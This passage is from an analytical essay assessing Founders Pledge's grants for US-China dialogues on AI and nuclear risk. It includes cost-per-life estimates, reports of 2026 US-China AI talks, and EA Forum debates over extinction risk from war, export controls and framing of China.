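Founders Pledge had not necessarily abandoned diplomacy. Martin was writing only about frontier AI, and other parts of the Program may have funded dialogues in the same months. Inter Mediate's award, which the consortium announced in January 2026, was for one such project, though Founders Pledge had already counted its share in 2025. In October the Fund gave $100,000 for dialogues on AI and nuclear weapons. It also gave $80,000 for work on how a conflict in space could turn nuclear, including discussions with a Shanghai institute and an exercise with Russians.

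Still, the five grants are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "precondition". Martin justified them on other grounds, mainly that regulators had deadlines and lacked skills. In practice, Founders Pledge appears to treat cooperation as one important route to safety among several, which is more defensible than the position on its web page.

### What Lerner looks for in a security grant

In a Forum discussion of whether effective altruists spend too much on forecasting, Lerner wrote that he had investigated a large Founders Pledge grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. The think tank was probably the International Institute for Strategic Studies, since Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* includes a grant to launch a forecasting programme there and bring its methods into NATO governments.

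Almost everyone Lerner interviewed valued the work that goes into making a forecast, and saw its accuracy as something like a side effect. That work includes asking a useful question, bringing disagreements into the open, breaking the reasoning into parts and updating it as events unfold. Lerner, himself a successful forecaster, doubted that any important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. He thought the best case for forecasting grants was that they build institutions with better judgment. He also thought that effective altruists were more enthusiastic about forecasting than their evidence justified, though it was too early to call the work a failure.

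One could make a similar case for dialogues, whose main product may be officials who understand their rivals better, though Lerner did not make that comparison.

### What a life saved might cost

Suppose a donor spends $1 million on dialogues, which pays for between three and ten sessions. Those sessions might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting the risk of human extinction from AI by 0.03 percentage points, the amount in the earlier example of slightly better relations. With 8 billion people alive, a cut of that size would save 2.4 million lives in expectation. A 1 in 1,000 chance of achieving it therefore saves 2,400 expected lives at about $417 each, roughly one-twelfth of the $5,000 per life that Lerner uses for GiveWell's top charities.

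If the chance of success is 1 in 100,000, the same money saves 24 lives at about $41,700 each, and the malaria charity saves far more lives per dollar. The two are equally cost-effective if the chance is 1 in 12,000.

No one has measured this probability, and Ruhl's cases don't show whether it is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The dialogues could also do harm, which makes their net benefit even harder to estimate. If they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping and a 1 in 1,250 chance of doing equal damage, the net benefit falls by four-fifths and the cost rises to about $2,080 per life. If they are even slightly more likely to do that damage than to help, the donation makes things worse on average. Donors who also count future generations would accept a much lower chance of success, but they would still need to know that the expected effect was positive.

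### US-China talks on AI in late 2026

The prospects for diplomacy looked poor in the summer of 2026. In August, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) discussed how far apart the two countries had moved on AI governance. But on 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington between Presidents Trump and Xi, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They scheduled the next exchange for November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue.

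Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries. Wu wrote that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, and the Chinese statement gave few details. A few days earlier, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported on the proposal for AI alerts. Experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite deep mistrust and American accusations that China steals AI technology.

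The agreement is good evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI while competing hard over it, so the problem looks more tractable than it did in August. It is weaker evidence that philanthropy helps, since the two leaders may have agreed for their own reasons. It could also weaken the case for some grants, because a donor adds little by arranging a conversation that governments are already having. Unofficial experts would be more useful on the details the announcements left open, such as what counts as an AI incident, how much each side must disclose and who answers the call. They could also keep talking if the official dialogue collapsed, which is a real possibility given that Trump had escalated a trade war with China only the year before.

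## How the Effective Altruism Forum responded

Forum users vote posts up or down, and the total is the post's karma. Karma measures how much attention and approval a post received, not whether it is correct. The table shows karma for some of the posts in the EA Forum's listing on great-power conflict as of June 2026.

| Subject of the post | Posted by | Date | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
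| A Chinese invasion of Taiwan | Joel McGuire | June 2025 | 179 | 34 |
| American limits on AI exports to China | Clare | October 2022 | 161 | 20 |
| How bad a war could get | Clare | November 2022 | 130 | 11 |
| Great-power conflict as a risk factor | Clare | February 2022 | 122 | 22 |
| Donors' guide to nuclear risk | Ruhl | July 2023 | 83 | 15 |
| Pugwash as a case of Track II diplomacy | rani_martin | September 2022 | 82 | 5 |
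| Founders Pledge report on Track II diplomacy | Ruhl | July 2024 | 22 | 2 |
| Link to an article on US-China hotlines | Ruhl | June 2024 | 11 | 0 |

Clare's posts did well, but Ruhl's work on diplomacy drew very little interest. The subject can't fully explain this, because the Pugwash case study got almost four times the karma of Ruhl's Track II report. McGuire's post may have drawn more interest because it dealt with a specific war and had a title about how readers could help avoid it. The research closest to the Program's grants has received almost no scrutiny on the Forum.

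### Comments on Clare's model

Clare thanked Lerner, among others, for help preparing the posts. The first, on conflict as a risk factor, drew several objections relevant to AI.

Stefan Schubert responded to Clare's finding that nearly all the modelled risk came from future weapons. If that is right, today's nuclear arsenals, and perhaps Russia, matter less. Schubert suggested focusing on the countries most likely to develop the new technologies, which might include Britain, France or Israel. This is a problem for a programme organised around great powers, because other countries can also matter a lot to AI.

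Eighteen days before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Wei Dai asked what great powers would still fight over. Dai argued that many earlier wars were about farmland or minerals, but that occupying another country now almost always costs more than it brings in. Dai acknowledged that countries might still fight for ideology or for strategic reasons such as buffer states.

Another user, weeatquince, thought Clare had said too little about deterrence. Governments normally have no reason to build a weapon that would destroy everyone, including themselves. But a government might want its rivals to believe that it would use such a weapon if attacked, and the easiest way to convince them is to build a system that really would use it.

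Arepo cited a footnote in MacAskill's book about research suggesting that wars come from equality between powers, not from one overtaking another. If that is right and China is catching up with the United States, helping China grow faster would shorten the dangerous period. This is nearly the opposite of the argument for a secure American lead, though both treat near-equality as the dangerous stage.

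In the most productive exchange, a user called MichaelA challenged Clare's claim, based on research by Luisa Rodriguez, that extinction was very unlikely even if a war killed 99.99% of humanity. MichaelA objected that Rodriguez had studied only fairly direct routes to extinction, leaving out indirect ones such as a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation. Clare agreed to edit the post but still expected civilisation to recover within decades or centuries. Clare cited Europe's recovery within a few years of the Second World War and a study that found heavily bombed parts of Vietnam were no poorer than other areas 27 years after the war there.

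MichaelA replied that even a recovery that takes a century is little comfort if the coming century is unusually important, because much could happen while societies were still shaken, and they might handle it worse. Clare admitted to having unknowingly assumed that decisive events would come only after civilisation had recovered, and called the assumption "pretty questionable". The concession strengthens the link between war and AI, because a war could do lasting damage just by leaving governments in poor shape when powerful AI arrives.

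### Whether to spend before or after a nuclear war starts

Lerner contributed extensive feedback and edits to *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Ruhl's Founders Pledge guide for donors. The guide argues that funders neglect what happens after the first nuclear weapon goes off, including ways to stop a small nuclear war from becoming a large one.

Vasco Grilo, a frequent critic of high estimates of catastrophic risk, disputed the claim of neglect. He assumed a 0.1% chance each year of an all-out nuclear war and that the world would spend $1 trillion responding to one, which makes expected spending on the aftermath $1 billion a year. Philanthropists spend about $30 million a year on preventing nuclear war, so by this measure prevention is more neglected.

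Ruhl answered that money might arrive too late or not at all, because a nuclear war could escalate faster than any funder can act and could wipe out the investments that funders draw on. New food technologies and changes to military plans also take years. Grilo accepted that preparation is more effective than a late response, and tried assuming it is 30 times as effective. On that assumption, the $1 billion counts for about $33 million, which makes the two kinds of work about equally neglected.

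Johannes Ackva, Ruhl's colleague at Founders Pledge, thought the multiplier should probably be in the thousands, and that for some projects it might be infinite. Nobody can set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow once they are fighting a nuclear war. With a multiplier of 1,000, the $1 billion would count for only $1 million. Ackva's reply seems right for hotlines and dialogues, which depend on contacts made in calmer times, but less convincing for food relief, which a surviving government could still buy.

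Grilo also questioned the guide's premise that the harm from nuclear war grows faster than the size of the war. In one set of climate simulations, the number of people left without food rose roughly in proportion to the soot in the upper atmosphere. That result covers only famine, and a large war might also cause governments and trade to break down in ways that a small one would not.

Other Forum users were more sympathetic. In *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, Benjamin Todd (2024) pointed out that philanthropic funding for nuclear security had fallen from $50 million to $30 million a year after its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, pulled out, and compared this with the $100 million cost of the film *Oppenheimer*.

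### Whether a nuclear war could end humanity

Shortly after that film came out, Rockwell (2023) asked in *Nuclear safety/security* why effective altruists gave nuclear war less attention than AI or biosecurity. Jackson Wagner guessed that the biggest obstacle was a lack of access. AI researchers in the San Francisco area went to some of the same social events as effective altruists, but Wagner knew nobody in the American nuclear command or China's rocket force.

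Nathan Young gave a different reason. He thought a nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone, and that the long-term future would probably be fine if 1,000 to 10,000 people survived. Lerner replied that people often make this claim and ought to defend it. He wrote that the evidence was limited and that a species that loses 99.9999% of its members would normally be at significant risk of extinction. He thought the uncertainty was enough reason to want to avoid coming that close to extinction.

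Young cited Rodriguez's estimate that about 300 people could rebuild the human race, and put the chance of recovery at 60% to 90% even in this near-worst case. He expected a real nuclear war to leave hundreds of millions alive. Lerner answered that wrongly dismissing an extinction risk could be extremely harmful, though he was not asking anyone to assume the opposite of what Young expected. He didn't want to extend this reasoning to everything. He said nobody needs to treat bad zoning laws as a threat to humanity, but nuclear war is one of the very few things that could kill huge numbers of people.

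Lerner also conceded that the arguments for ranking nuclear war below other extinction risks "are strong and reasonable people can disagree". He added that some nuclear grants could still be excellent even if the field as a whole deserved less money.

Lerner's limited claim holds up. By Young's own figures, humanity would have a 10% to 40% chance of never recovering from a war that left so few survivors, which is not "fine". But Lerner did not show that a war was likely to leave so few, and Young's doubts about that are reasonable. Young also miscalculated how long the survivors' food would last. He wrote that stocks able to feed a city of a million for three days would last 1,000 people for 30 years, but they would last about eight.

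Several months later, *Can a war cause human extinction* (Grilo, 2024) challenged Clare's estimate of about a 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century. Grilo, who had not taken part in the earlier discussion, used the record of past wars to estimate the annual chance at about 6 in 100 trillion.

Clare accepted that the original figure was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, but thought Grilo had overcorrected. In the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction*, Clare objected that about a third of the data came from wars before 1900, when nobody could fight across several continents at once. Another commenter pointed out that the same method would make AI look harmless, since judging by past deaths from cars and factory machines, one would conclude that machines pose no threat to humanity. This objection is a serious problem for Grilo's method, because Clare was mainly worried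 about weapons that don't exist yet.

In February 2024 Grilo estimated the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war, in a post that had 41 karma and 22 comments in the EA Forum's *Nuclear risk skepticism* listing. Grilo assumed a 1.31% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.22% chance that this leaves the world unable to grow enough food for everyone, and a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage leads to extinction. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 1.8 billion a year. Grilo then took the geometric mean of that and the much lower figure from past wars, which gave about 1 in 170 billion.

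The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest part. Grilo took it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A commenter objected that this is the risk for an ordinary species in an ordinary year, not for one that is starving. Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals and would face a similar risk only during such a famine. That reply is an analogy, unsupported by data on famine. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the first calculation would give about 1 in 1.8 million a year.

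Another commenter thought such a tiny estimate didn't account enough for the chance that the model was wrong. Someone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that the true annual risk is above 1 in 100,000 should put the overall risk at no less than 1 in a million. Grilo makes a good case that direct extinction from nuclear war is very unlikely, but the precise figure deserves little trust.

### Why the dispute matters less for AI

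Grilo estimated the annual extinction risk from AI at 1 in 100,000, about 1.7 million times the estimate for nuclear war, and advised donors worried about extinction to focus on AI. Founders Pledge could accept this ranking and still fund diplomacy, because its argument about AI does not depend on a war that kills everyone. A smaller war, or hostility without fighting, could also damage cooperation on AI.

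One commenter agreed with Grilo about direct extinction but said a war between NATO and Russia might indirectly make a permanent dictatorship more likely, by wrecking both sides and leaving China dominant just as someone was building AGI. Grilo answered that people who care mainly about such indirect effects should usually work on them directly, because it would be suspicious if the best ways to limit the immediate damage of nuclear war were also the best ways to prevent a dictatorship like that.

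Ruhl had already tried to get around the extinction debate in an *AMA* (2023), an open question-and-answer session with Forum users. Ruhl argued that nuclear war would be terrible for people alive today and could also worsen other dangers, and asked what would happen to the supply of computing power for AI after a limited nuclear war in the Indo-Pacific. A questioner worried that such work has to pass through awareness, funding and policymakers before it reduces any risk, and can fail at each stage. Ruhl agreed this was difficult, and thought the best approach was to keep improving comparisons between grants.

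Grilo's point about indirect effects is a bigger challenge to the Program than the tiny probabilities. Talks between American and Chinese experts on AI easily meet that challenge because they address the danger directly. Nuclear projects need a further argument if their main purpose is to make AI safer. In 2025 the Fund gave more to just two nuclear projects than to all its US-China talks mainly about AI. It can defend the nuclear grants by the lives they might save, but that is a different argument from the one about AI.

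### The charge of pushing a cold war with China

The American socialist magazine Jacobin complained instead that longtermists were making conflict between the great powers more likely. Its article *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) described them as key players in President Biden's October 2022 decision to restrict semiconductor exports to China. A later article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), focused on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank funded by Open Philanthropy. The article reported that people from the centre held senior White House posts and had earlier argued for using export rules to slow China's progress in AI.

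A Forum user summarised the first article in *Longtermists are pushing a new cold war with China* (2023), a post that received 38 karma and 16 comments. The article blamed the controls for both a shortage and an oversupply of chips. One commenter thought they had caused neither, but agreed that the Georgetown centre had contributed a lot to the controls and found the increase in tension "fairly concerning". Much of the remaining discussion was about whether Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, counted as a longtermist.

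The summary lists Schmidt, the former congressional candidate Carrick Flynn, the Georgetown centre and RAND among the people and groups responsible, but not Founders Pledge. The charge still applies to Founders Pledge indirectly, because it made or recommended gifts to a RAND initiative. A critic might also point to its 2025 grant for AI talks with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which Beijing could see as an attempt to organise suppliers against China. Its dialogues with Chinese experts are evidence against that reading. If Jacobin is right about the export controls, donors in the same movement have been funding both efforts to restrain China and efforts to reassure it.

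Some Forum users came to a similar view independently. After the 2024 report to Congress that had also worried Founders Pledge, one wrote in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* (2024) that the community had been careless and contributed to an arms race. Another saw very little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. By August 2026, Jacobin had turned to criticizing Silicon Valley, which *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* accused of using fear of China to escape regulation.

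Sourbut (2023), in *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?*, criticized a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, for describing "China" as trying to keep its access to advanced chips by smuggling them, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. Sourbut objected that no single actor called China had done all this. Nvidia, an American company, had designed the chips that fell just under the limit, and smuggling requires sellers as well as buyers. Sourbut argued that writing as if two countries were fighting over chips encourages readers to see the countries as enemies and overlook chances to cooperate.

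A writer for the newsletter accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage to name Nvidia. Clare also agreed that discussions of AI policy fall too quickly into "us against them", but thought Sourbut had underestimated governments, which subsidise chip factories, restrict exports and regulate companies. The Taiwanese government had also provided half the starting money for the chip manufacturer TSMC. Clare's view gained support in 2026, when the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

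Sourbut did not mention Founders Pledge, but the criticism applies to its example of Nation A and Nation B, in which each country decides as a unit how carefully to test its AI. A Chinese official reassured by a dialogue still has to influence the companies that build the models. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, had the impression that the Chinese government was more willing than the American one to direct private companies in the national interest. If so, persuading officials may do less to change what companies do in the United States than in China.
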